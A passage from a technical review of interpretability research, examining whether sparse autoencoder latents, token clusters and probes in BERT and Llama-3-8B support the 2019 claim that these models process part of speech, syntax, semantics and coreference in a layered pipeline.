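Yun and colleagues tested this on the Brown corpus, which is hand-labelled for part of speech. They compared the latent's activation on "left" as a verb with its activation on all other uses of the word. The average activations were the same at layer 0, differed at layer 2 and differed more at layer 4, where a single threshold nearly separated the two groups. This comparison avoids the problem with the importance score because it uses the same sentences at each layer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the verb from this one activation at layer 4.

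| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger (an older tagging program) | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Latent 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

One number from layer 4, a third of the way up the model, performs as well here as a BERT fully fine-tuned for tagging. This is good evidence that BERT represents this distinction, for this word, in a separate unit by that layer.

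This result is not evidence that latents are better taggers than BERT. The logistic regression only had to sort the uses of "left", while the two taggers have to handle every word. "Left" occurs a few hundred times in the Brown corpus of about a million words, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to roughly one occurrence. Yun and colleagues also picked the word after seeing what activated the latent, so we can't tell how many other ambiguous words would do as well.

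More importantly, a latent for "left" as a verb detects one use of one word, not verbs in general. If the dictionary had such a latent for every ambiguous word, a probe could combine them and score very well on part of speech even if no latent represented a part of speech. The test therefore agrees with the 2019 finding that context helps with tagging in the first few layers, but it does not show that BERT has anything like a tagging stage there.

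It is also unclear whether the latent represents a word sense. Yun and colleagues describe it as "leaving, exiting", but their examples include a man who left everything to his son and a government that left thousands unemployed. The latent seems to track the verb in general, which would make it closer to a part-of-speech distinction than to a word sense.

The examples for their other early latents are mixed, although they report that the top words for each have a single sense. One of the three examples for "light" as the thing that makes objects visible is a light-brown Volkswagen, and a longer list adds light horsemen and a light-industrial building. Only six of the 15 examples listed for "park" as a personal name are about a person called Park. The others include the band Linkin Park, South Park and a theme park. One early latent covers more than a single word, with examples about trees,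 plants and orchards.

*Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (2023) describes a method for identifying word senses from sparse codes. It takes a corpus in which people have marked the sense of each word and computes how much more often each sparse coordinate is active on a given sense than chance would predict. Applying this method at each of BERT's layers would extend the test from the single word "left" to a whole vocabulary.

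### Patterns that match no pipeline stage

For each of the later latents, Yun and colleagues described the pattern that its top examples shared. They then took the 200 tokens that activated the latent most at each of four layers and counted how many fitted the description.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time span in years | 97.0% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
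| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doing or making something again | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Places written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |
| Introducing someone by name and career | 15.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Lists of nouns | 8.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Consecutive years, as in football seasons | 0% | 100% | 85.0% | 95.5% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
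| Unit exchange, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

None of these patterns is a stage of the classical pipeline, although some overlap with named entities, and their order in the table doesn't follow the pipeline either. The latent for "something unfortunate happened", which depends on meaning, already fits that description at layer 4, while the latent for an institution followed by its abbreviation, which depends largely on layout, is still unreliable at layer 10. A simpler explanation is that some patterns require more context than others. A word like "died" is almost enough to identify a misfortune, while a unit conversion requires two quantities and a pair of brackets. This matches Slobodkin and colleagues' argument that the distance between words can make a task look deep. The explanation doesn't fit every row, since a time span also takes several tokens.

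A latent that scores 0% can still be active. At layers 4 and 6, the unit-exchange latent is most active on brackets and numbers in general, such as a journal's volume and issue or an actor's name after a film role. It becomes most active on conversions only at layer 8. A single latent can therefore stand for different features at different layers, which a curve of its strength cannot show.

The percentages also measure only what share of the top 200 examples fit the description. They don't show what share of all unit conversions activate the latent, or whether its weaker activations fit the description. Some of the listed examples are near-duplicates. The patterns depend on the text, and the examples read like encyclopedia articles about football, albums and warships, which probably explains why the dictionary has a latent for football seasons.

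### What the "consecutive adjectives" latent responds to

Yun and colleagues tested one latent more closely by editing one of its top examples at layer 8. These examples contain several adjectives in a row, and the one they edited is a quotation that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original quotation | 9.5 |
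| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| First adjectives removed, leaving "thrilling and sometimes downright silly" | 7.8 |
| Neutral words such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| All listed adjectives but "thrilling" replaced by an unknown-word token | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took the results to confirm their description, since texts closer to the pattern produced higher activations. But shortening the list lowered the activation less than making it neutral did. If the latent only tracked adjectives in a row, shortening the list should have lowered it more. A better description might be "a critic's verdict, usually as a list of adjectives", which would also fit the top examples, nearly all from reviews. This description mixes grammar, meaning and genre, and no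 label in the 2019 tasks would have matched it.

Yun and colleagues list a few latents with grammatical descriptions, for the possessive "'s", relative clauses (such as "which seats 19") and the past tense. They place all three among the patterns that emerge after the early layers. If these descriptions are right, some basic grammar has its own latent only in the upper half of BERT. The "past tense" description is doubtful because nearly all of that latent's examples are about magazines ranking songs or companies releasing them. The "male name" description of another latent is also doubtful because its top examples include a species of dinosaur.

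### Long-range patterns sorted by hand

Yun and colleagues' third group consists of patterns that span a longer passage. One latent is active at layer 10 when a text repeats itself, whatever the repeated words are, and another is active at the beginning of biographies. To find out which words such a latent depends on, the researchers replaced random words with an unknown-word token, recomputed the activation each time, and fitted a linear model to the results. For the biography latent, the important words were those giving a name, a date of birth, a career and a family relation.

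These experiments show that the latents depend on words far apart, but not that long-range patterns appear in later layers than phrase patterns. The importance curves of the two groups look alike, so Yun and colleagues separated the groups by reading the examples. The dictionary therefore supports a division between early and later layers, and Yun and colleagues distinguish the third level by the length of the patterns.

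The repetition latent would not track coreference, because it would miss a pair such as "Maria" and "she" and would be active on a repeated phrase that refers to nothing.

### Clusters instead of latents

Yun and colleagues never counted how many latents correspond to nouns, verbs or phrases at each layer. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this kind of count in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, but with clusters instead of latents. Clustering puts each token in exactly one group, based on whatever most affects its vector. A sparse dictionary can describe the same token with several latents at once, so if "Maria" is a name, a subject and the first word of the sentence, the dictionary can have a latent for each.

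Dalvi and colleagues sorted the vectors for about 210,000 tokens of news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer of a 12-layer BERT that keeps capital letters. Annotators judged 87% of 279 top-layer clusters meaningful. Of their 174 labels, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. Many clusters made finer distinctions than any standard label set. For instance, they separated decimal numbers that were percentages from those that were sums of money, though a part-of-speech tagger gives both the same tag.

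To compare layers, they used existing label sets and counted a cluster as matching a label if at least 90% of its tokens had that label.

| Labels | Clusters matched at layer 12 | Where matches are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Shared letter sequences | 2.0% | Starting vectors, falling steadily after that |
| Suffixes | 0.5% | Lower-middle layers |
| WordNet (groups of words related in meaning) | 3.9% | Starting vectors and lower layers |
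| Psychological word categories | 1.5% | Starting vectors and lower layers |
| Capitalisation | 23% | Higher layers |
| Part of speech | 30% | Middle and higher layers |
| Semantic tags (such as type of name or quantity) | 10% | Middle and higher layers |
| Phrase type | 6.3% | Middle and higher layers |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 8.7% | Middle and higher layers |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5% | Last layers |

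With nine coarse parts of speech in place of the full set, the matches at layer 12 rose from 30% to 50%.

Part of speech appears late here, with minimal matches in the lower layers, although probes can detect it there and its expected layer is the earliest of any property probed. Both results can be right, because a token's vector in the lower layers mostly reflects the word itself. The clusters there form around spelling and word meaning, but a probe can still find the few directions that separate nouns from verbs. By the middle layers, part of speech shapes the vectors enough to form its own clusters.

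The study's design also biases part of speech towards the upper layers. Dalvi and colleagues left out closed-class words, such as determiners and pronouns, and all words that occurred more than ten times. Determiners were among the earliest words in Aoyama and Schneider's results, so the filter removed some of the words most likely to appear in the lower layers. The part-of-speech, phrase and semantic labels came from taggers built on BERT, which might favour the way BERT's upper layers group words.

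The same filter may explain why Dalvi and colleagues' results conflict with those of Jawahar and colleagues, whose clusters matched phrase types best at layer 1. Jawahar and colleagues clustered whole phrases, and one can often recognise a prepositional phrase from its preposition, but Dalvi and colleagues' data contained no prepositions.

Part of speech, phrase types, detailed grammar and semantic tags all show similar trends across the layers, and word meaning in the WordNet sense comes before all of them. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to seven models and again found that properties such as shared affixes dominate the lower layers, while morphology and syntax are better represented in the middle and higher ones. These studies agree with the probing results mainly in finding that surface properties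 come first. They find no classical sequence among the remaining properties.

### Sparse autoencoders on BERT

Few sparse autoencoders in the strict sense seem to have been trained on BERT. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, trained some with 1,024 latents on layers 3, 6 and 12, before and after fine-tuning BERT to classify film reviews, app reviews and news headlines. Before fine-tuning, the layer 3 latents for film reviews were most active on general words such as prepositions and articles. Those in layer 6 were active on a mixture of general and sentiment words, and those in layer 12 were broadly active without a clear pattern. After fine-tuning on film reviews, layer 12 distinguished praise from criticism, while layer 3 became active on words like "plot" and "director".

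This is weak evidence about the pipeline. Nadipalli chose the three layers because earlier work had described BERT as a pipeline, so the study assumes the order it would need to test. Nadipalli interpreted only the three highest-variance latents in each dictionary, using a handful of sentences and no linguistic labels. Each dictionary also has only 1,024 latents for 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves little room to separate features.

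The fine-tuning results are also hard to reconcile. Nadipalli concludes that early layers keep their general representations, and the average vectors at those layers hardly changed, but the layer 3 latents changed a lot. Averaging may have hidden real changes in the vectors for individual words, or two separately trained dictionaries may have produced different high-variance latents. Training two dictionaries on the same unaltered BERT would show how much they differ by chance.

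*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a much wider autoencoder, with 24,576 latents, for BERT and its successor RoBERTa. It takes the vector from one layer and reconstructs the vector at a higher one. Its latents describe the relation between two layers, so it is hard to use them to determine what a single layer represents.

### The 2019 claims in this evidence

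Among the claims people attach to the 2019 experiment, the early position of part of speech gets the most support, though that support is partial. The "left" latent shows one part-of-speech distinction in a separate unit by layer 4, but the clusters indicate that part of speech becomes a main way of grouping words only later. Together, these findings are compatible with an early stage in which tags become readable, but not with one in which BERT sorts words by tag.

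If semantics means word meaning, the evidence counts against the claim that syntax precedes semantics, because word meaning appears in the lowest layers in Dalvi and colleagues' clusters and at layer 4 in several of Yun and colleagues' latents. But Tenney and colleagues compared syntax with semantic roles, or who did what to whom. Neither the dictionary study nor the cluster study tested for these roles or for the relation between a verb and its subject. Both would be hard to find with these methods because they are relations between words, and a latent or a cluster describes one token at a time.

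For the same reason, these studies give no evidence on whether coreference comes last. The claim that syntax is localised and semantics diffuse also remains untested, since the importance score can look spread out even when each token's activation is brief. None of them followed how BERT's labels changed for a sentence like the one about Toronto.

Yun and colleagues tested how the latents respond to changes in the input text, but not how removing a latent affects BERT's predictions. Their dictionary is therefore evidence of which distinctions have separate units in BERT, while Elazar and colleagues' removal experiments are still better evidence of which ones it uses.

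## Part of speech in a sparse autoencoder of Llama-3-8B

Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT has a latent for "left" as a verb, but they didn't check whether any latent stands for verbs in general. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for latents for every part of speech in Llama-3-8B, a decoder from Meta. They found that no part of speech corresponds to a single latent, although about 500 latents together are enough to tag text fairly accurately. But a classifier that uses only the model's starting vectors, which contain no context, is just as accurate. The study therefore shows more about how a dictionary divides up parts of speech than about when the model computes them.

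### The text, the dictionary and the probes

The text comes from GUM, an English treebank (a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar) that includes academic writing, news, legal documents and social media. It has 14,353 sentences and about 252,000 words and punctuation marks, each labelled with one of 17 part-of-speech tags. Six tags are for open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which often gain new words. Eight are for closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, which have few members and rarely gain new ones. The other three are for punctuation, symbols and anything that fits no other tag.

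The dictionary is EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, a public set of sparse autoencoders for different layers of the model. Each has 131,072 latents, 32 times the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's vectors. The main analysis uses layer 30, near the top of the model's 32 layers.

When Llama splits a word into several tokens, Bondielli and colleagues use the first one, because they say the word's identity "first becomes available" there. This is doubtful for split words, and Li and Subramani use the last token instead. If Llama splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds", for example, the vector for "up" can't contain the verb ending. Rare words are the most likely to be split, and most of them belong to open classes, so using the first token may make the open classes look more scattered than they are.

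For each tag, the researchers trained a linear probe on the latents' activations to separate tokens with that tag from all others. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only some of the latents. The noun probe still used 10,043 latents and the determiner probe 2,647. A positive weight means the latent's activation makes the tag more likely.

### Counting the latents behind a category

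Most of those thousands of latents contribute very little. To find out how many matter, Bondielli and colleagues ranked each tag's latents by positive weight and went down the list until nearly every token with the tag had at least one active latent. For a tag $c$ with tokens $T_c$, the coverage of the top $k$ latents $L_c^{(k)}$ is

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some latent in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ is active on } t\right]$$

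where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The size of the tag's group is the smallest $k$ with a coverage of at least 95%.

As an invented example, suppose a text has 20 determiners: "the" 12 times, "a" five times, "this" twice and "every" once.

| Rank (invented example) | Latent is active on | Newly covered tokens | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" | 12 | 60% |
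| 2 | "the" at the start of a sentence | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | "a" | 5 | 85% |
| 4 | "this" | 2 | 95% |

The group has four latents, although three would be enough, because the ranking uses the probe's weights and doesn't account for overlap between latents. None of the four represents determiners in general, so a small group isn't evidence that the model has a "determiner" unit. The measure also doesn't reflect what else a latent is active on. The count would still be four if the latent for "a" were also active on half the nouns.

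### From 4 latents to 82

The group sizes in this table are calculated from the percentages that Bondielli and colleagues published. Distinctiveness, in the last column, measures how little the groups overlap.

| Part of speech | Class | Tokens in the training data | Latents for 95% coverage | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions | Closed | 5,854 | 4 | 0.261 |
| Particles | Closed | 4,314 | 8 | 0.317 |
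| Determiners | Closed | 14,307 | 11 | 0.350 |
| Prepositions | Closed | 16,655 | 16 | 0.350 |
| Pronouns | Closed | 15,197 | 20 | 0.225 |
| Auxiliary verbs | Closed | 9,682 | 28 | 0.301 |
| Nouns | Open | 29,289 | 34 | 0.336 |
| Interjections | Open | 1,860 | 38 | 0.093 |
| Verbs | Open | 18,642 | 52 | 0.303 |
| Proper nouns | Open | 10,144 | 60 | 0.273 |
| Adverbs | Open | 8,556 | 72 | 0.217 |
| Adjectives | Open | 11,489 | 81 | 0.305 |

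The largest group, with 82 latents, is for the leftover tag, which has only 331 tokens. The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, or 0.4% of the dictionary, and 12% of those latents belong to more than one group.

The 498 selected latents are closely related to part of speech. A classifier that uses only these latents to choose among all 17 tags is right 87% of the time in cross-validation, about as often as one that uses the whole dictionary. Replacing half of them with random latents lowered accuracy to 69%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 24%. Always guessing "noun" would be right about 17% of the time.

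The closed classes come closest to having one latent each. One latent has by far the largest weight in the determiner probe (about 5.5), and the same is true for coordinating conjunctions (4.3), while the top weight for adjectives is only 0.8. But a latent with a large weight isn't necessarily active on most tokens of the class. Its activations may be small, or it may be very reliable on only a few words. A more direct test would be to score the best single latent for each tag on both the tokens it misses and the tokens it wrongly includes.

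### Overlap between the groups

Coverage leaves open whether a group is specific to its tag. To test that, Bondielli and colleagues took sentences they had not used to select the latents and measured $M_{c,c'}$, the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ is active. The distinctiveness of a tag is then

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The measure is 1 if only the tag's own group is ever active on its tokens. If all 17 groups were active on every token, it would be 1/17, or about 0.06, which the researchers treat as the chance level. The mean over all tags is 0.27.

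The sum in the denominator is the average number of groups active on a token with tag $c$. The determiner group is active on 97.7% of determiners and the tag's distinctiveness is 0.350, so a determiner activates an average of 0.977 / 0.350, or 2.8, groups. An interjection activates about ten, probably because the treebank uses this tag for words like "well", "like" and "God" that are usually other parts of speech. A distinctiveness of 0.27 is well above a chance level that assumes maximum overlap, but it corresponds to between three and four groups per token, which is far from one group per part of speech.

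Closed classes are also not clearly more distinctive than open ones. Nouns, verbs and adjectives all score above 0.3, while pronouns score 0.225.

A second test used short constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs. The right group was active on 94% of the tokens on average, but only 19% of all active groups matched the token's tag. Adding an adjective, as in "There is a loyal dog", activated more of the adjective latents, so the groups do respond to the right kind of word. However, several latents track the first position in the text. They were active on the pronoun "I" at the start of these sentences, but when the researchers put "1." in front, they became active on the number instead. A probe had linked these latents to a part of speech because certain words often come first.

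### Word variety or abstraction

A class with only a few fixed words, such as determiners, can be covered by a few word-specific latents, as in the invented example, without any general category. Bondielli and colleagues therefore argue that the small groups are not a sign that Llama represents determiners more abstractly than adjectives. Their constructed sentences support this reading. When the determiner was always "the", the same share of the determiner latents was active every time, and the share varied only when the sentences mixed different determiners.

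Research on individual neurons (the single numbers in a model's vectors) had already found a similar difference. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert* (2018) reports that translation models spread information about nouns, verbs and adjectives over several dozen neurons, but needed fewer than ten for categories such as question adverbs. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reports the same tendency in BERT and three other models, where interjections and the particle "to" needed few neurons and plural proper nouns needed many. So sparse autoencoders don't create the difference between open and closed classes.

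Word variety can't be the whole explanation, though. Nouns are the most common tag in the treebank and surely include more different words than adjectives do, yet covering them takes only 34 latents, compared with 81 for adjectives. Auxiliary verbs have very few forms but take almost as many latents as nouns. If each noun latent were specific to a single word, 34 of them could not cover 95% of 29,289 tokens, so at least some must be active on large sets of nouns. Those latents could be specific to nouns or also active on verbs and adjectives, and coverage doesn't distinguish between these cases.

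The group sizes also change with depth. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the count at layers 2 and 15. The number of latents for prepositions fell from 71 at layer 2 to 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30, while the number for nouns went from 12 to 38 to 34. The text is the same at every layer, so its variety of words can't explain these changes. Either Llama represents the two classes differently as depth increases, or the three separately trained dictionaries happened to divide them up differently.

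### How far the words alone get

The baselines matter more than the group sizes for the pipeline question. Macro F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, with rare tags counting as much as common ones.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw vectors, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Raw starting vectors (layer 0) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
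| Random label for each word form | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The SAE row seems to refer to the 498 selected latents, since Bondielli and colleagues say this probe uses about one-eighth as many inputs as a probe on the raw vectors.

At layer 0, a probe can only learn the usual tag for each word, so it has to tag "run" the same way in "a run" and "they run". It still matches the latents from layer 30 on both measures. Its result is also close to that for BERT, where Tenney and colleagues' probe got 89% of tags right at layer 0. On these averages, the latents show no sign of containing more information about part of speech than the words alone.

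Equal averages can come from different mistakes. The latents might tag "run" correctly in both phrases but lose the same number of points on rare words instead. Separate scores for words that can have more than one tag would show whether this happens, and would also be the fairest test of whether the latents capture grammar or vocabulary.

The raw vectors at layer 30 give an error rate of 8%, compared with 12% for the starting vectors. Layer 30 therefore contains some information about tags that comes from context, but the classifier can't recover all of it from the latents. Using only 498 latents is probably not the main cause, because the whole dictionary performed about as well. More likely, the autoencoder loses the information when it compresses the vector into a few active latents. Bondielli and colleagues say that they don't regard SAEs as better probes, and that the advantage of a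 dictionary is that it shows which units carry the information. This is a reasonable defence, but the pipeline claim is about the contextual part of tagging, which is the part most likely to be missing from their dictionary.

The random-label control assigns one random tag to each word form, as Li and Subramani's does. In the paper's text, the control has an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.88 and 0.97 for the real labels, but the table of baselines lists the real-label macro F1 as 0.78. The 0.97 is probably a slip, since it would make the gap in macro F1 55 points, and the text gives a gap of 34 to 37 points, which fits 0.78.

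Bondielli and colleagues conclude from this gap that the identity of the word plays only a minor role. The result at layer 0 is hard to reconcile with that. Random labels rule out a probe that memorises words one at a time, but real tags are also easier to learn because similar words often share them. "Dog" and "cat" have similar starting vectors and are both nouns, so a probe that has seen one can guess the tag of the other. Random labels remove this shortcut. The gap therefore shows that Llama's vectors group words by part of speech, but that grouping could come entirely from the words themselves, without any context.

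### Grammatical number comes closer to a single latent

Part of speech may be too broad a category to have its own latent. Grammatical number is narrower, and Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, came much closer to finding a single latent for it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the starting vectors of three decoders and looked for latents that separate singular from plural nouns. Then they took pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and replaced the latent's value for the noun in one sentence with its value from the other. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, where 100% means the preference fully shifted to that of the other sentence.

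In Llama-3.1-8B, one latent had the largest effect in all three sentence types tested. Giving a plural noun the latent's singular value moved the model's preference by 33–88%, and the reverse swap moved it by 67–96%. Gemma-2-2B also had one dominant latent, although changing singular nouns to plural had a smaller effect there (25–37%). The much smaller Pythia-70M had seven or eight plural latents with partly different meanings. One was most active on people and organisations, another on objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words about art, learning and faith.

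Solinsky and Pakhomov found fewer latents for number in the larger models. One would expect more, since these models had larger dictionaries, which tend to split properties. They also suspect that their autoencoders sometimes divided a single feature in two, so some of the splitting in Pythia may be an artefact.

Nearly all of these latents mark the plural. Only one, in Llama, marks the singular, and it mattered in only one type of sentence. The models seem to treat a noun as singular when no plural latent is active. This complicates counting latents per category, because a model can distinguish two values well even when only one of them has a latent.

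The evidence further up the model also points to small groups of latents. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, along with probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. A small fraction of the latents had most of the influence on each probe, while many others had small effects. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every influential latent that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' performance to 61% on average, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%.

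These groups aren't specific to one grammatical value either. Singular number and masculine gender have 40.6% of their shared latents in common, which makes sense because a word such as French "il" expresses both. The probes also took the sum of all the token vectors in a sentence as input, so they could detect that a plural was present somewhere, but this doesn't show that the latents mark the right word.

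### Part of speech at different depths

The analysis of layer 30 can't test the claim that BERT processes part of speech first, because a tag that is readable at that layer could have been in the residual stream from the start. Testing a claim about order also requires measuring a second property in the same way, such as the relation between a verb and its subject, but Bondielli and colleagues studied only part of speech.

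Their results for other layers do show how its representation changes with depth.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in all groups together | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Macro F1 using only those latents | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

(The 0.81 for layer 30 seems to come from a separate training and test run. Cross-validation gave 0.76.)

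The first two rows hardly change, and the probes for individual tags were about equally good at every layer, dipping slightly near the top. Bondielli and colleagues take this as evidence that their findings hold throughout the model. But distinctiveness doubles between layers 2 and 15. If each group is active on about 95% of its own tokens, a token activates roughly six groups at layer 2 and three at layer 15. Part of speech is therefore readable almost from the start, but latents specific to one part of speech become more common later. Dalvi and colleagues' clusters in BERT showed a similar delay, with part of speech becoming a main way of grouping words later than a probe could first read it. Three layers with one dictionary each are thin evidence, but it is encouraging that such different methods agree.

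Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and found that those related to part of speech were mostly in layers 0 to 4. Individual tags such as "verb" predicted poorly whether these latents would be active. A broader class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted this better, scoring about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

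If Llama has similar latents, they would explain why Bondielli and colleagues found that the groups overlap heavily at layer 2 and that only 12 latents are enough to cover the nouns there. The earliest grammatical distinction with its own units might then be between content words and function words, which is cruder than anything in the classical pipeline. However, Sun and colleagues attribute the extra dense latents in layers 0 to 4 to chance variation in training the autoencoders, because latents active on more than 20% of tokens showed no such increase.

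The study by Durrani and colleagues comes closest to testing order in BERT itself with individual units. They trained one linear classifier on all 9,984 neurons of BERT-base, including the starting vectors, and kept only the neurons it relied on most. For part of speech, 400 neurons gave 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all of them. They repeated this for three other tasks.

| Task | Neurons needed | Where most of them are |
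|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | Spread over all layers |
| Semantic tags (such as location or event) | 400 | Layers 4–7 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | Middle and higher layers |
| Supertags (detailed syntactic categories, almost a full parse) | 1,500 | Spread out, but mostly the final layers |

In these results, part of speech has no layer of its own in BERT, and word meaning comes before syntax. The lack of a clear location may be peculiar to BERT, because the part-of-speech neurons were mostly in the lower layers in two of the other models, XLNet and a version of ELMo built from the same kind of layers as BERT. The method also has the same weakness as the 2019 mixing weights, because the classifier can often use either of two neighbouring layers without losing accuracy.

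The German latents described in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) follow a more familiar order, with stems and inflectional endings at layers 2 and 5, and function words and phrase boundaries at layers 8 and 9.

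## Agreement, syntactic structure and coreference in sparse features

Dependencies, semantic roles and coreference relate one word to another, and there is much less dictionary evidence about them than about part of speech. In the best-studied case, subject–verb agreement, researchers have followed information about plural nouns from latents at the bottom of a small decoder to latents for plural verbs near the top. No study seems to have used a dictionary to find the depth at which semantic roles or coreference appear, so the 2019 conclusion that coreference comes last is untested by this method.

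### Two words, one latent

An edge probe can label "Maria" and "she" as coreferent from their vectors in "Maria sold the car because she needed cash", even if BERT hasn't stored the link. If one vector marks a woman's name and the other a feminine pronoun, the probe can combine these features to predict the link correctly.

A latent's activation depends on the vector of a single token. A "woman's name" latent active on "Maria" and a "feminine pronoun" latent active on "she" would give an edge probe enough information to predict coreference, but neither latent represents the link between the two words. If the model does represent that link, it could do so in at least three ways.

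| Form | In the example sentence | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A latent on the later word | One latent is active on "she" only when the pronoun refers to the subject of the main clause | Activations on "she" |
| A group of latents | Several latents from "Maria", such as those for a name and for a seller, also become active on "she" | Latents that the two words share |
| An attention pattern | Latents on the two words raise the attention score between them, so "she" copies information from "Maria" | The query and key vectors, which determine the attention scores |

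In a decoder, only "she" or a later word can contain the link, whereas in BERT either word can.

The closest counterpart to the 2019 test would be an edge probe that takes the latents of both words as input instead of their raw vectors. It would measure how much of the relevant information the dictionary keeps, but it could succeed even if no latent represents the link between the words.

The number of possible links is another obstacle. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that a model can't have a separate unit for every combination of a word and a syntactic position, because there are far too many. They propose that models combine a vector for the word, $f$, with a vector for its position, $r$. For "The actor will see the chef", the model's vector would be approximately

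$$h = W\,\text{vec}\left(f_{actor} \otimes r_{subject} + f_{see} \otimes r_{verb} + f_{chef} \otimes r_{object}\right) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in $f$ by every number in $r$ to form a table. The operation vec flattens the table into a single list, and $W$ converts the list to the size of the model's vectors.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences that follow the example's template, using 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the formula captured more than 60% of the variation in the vector of the final full stop. For three models designed to produce sentence vectors, it captured more than 90%. They also report that sparse autoencoders constructed from the formula performed about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

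For these sentences, 159 latents would be enough (77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs), although the template allows 29,645 sentences. A single token can therefore contain grammatical relations as latents such as "actor as subject". Such a latent would be as specific as the one for "left" as a verb in BERT and wouldn't represent subjects in general.

The template also makes it impossible to tell what the position vectors represent, because the subject is always both the second word and the actor. Passive sentences would separate the subject from the actor. Zhang and McCoy's probes on the language models used only the last layer, so their results can't show how layers differ.

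### The structural probe

An edge probe takes a pair of words and predicts the relation between them. The probe Hewitt and Manning developed in 2019 instead recovers which words are linked, without labelling the links. Kennedy (2025) describes and extends this method in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*.

The probe treats a parse tree as a set of distances. In "Maria sold the car", the tree links "sold" to "Maria", "sold" to "car", and "car" to "the". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so it is 1 for "sold" and "car", 2 for "Maria" and "car", and 3 for "Maria" and "the". The probe learns a matrix $B$ so that

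$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{tree distance between words } i \text{ and } j$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of the two words at one layer. Training minimises the average error over all pairs of words in each sentence. To get a tree from the predicted distances, the researchers find the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links. If the probe linked "Maria" to "car" instead of "sold" but got the other two links right, it would score 67%. The score ignores which word is the head and what kind of relation it is, so a perfect result wouldn't show that the vectors mark Maria as the subject.

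Multiplying out the formula shows why a dictionary might miss this structure:

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 = \|Bh_i\|^2 + \|Bh_j\|^2 - 2\,(Bh_i)\cdot(Bh_j)$$

The last term depends on both vectors. Two words can be close in the tree because their vectors are similar in the directions that $B$ selects, even if neither word has a latent for the connection. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct both vectors accurately, and so preserve the tree, even if none of its latents looked syntactic.

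According to Kennedy, the structural probe performed best on BERT-large at layer 16 of 24. In the edge-probing results, the expected layer for dependencies was only 5.7, and even coreference had a centre of gravity just below 16. Those two numbers are not best single layers, and the structural probe has the harder task of finding the links. Still, the comparison limits the claim that syntax comes early in BERT. The type of a given relation becomes readable in the lower layers, but the whole tree is easiest to read two thirds of the way up.

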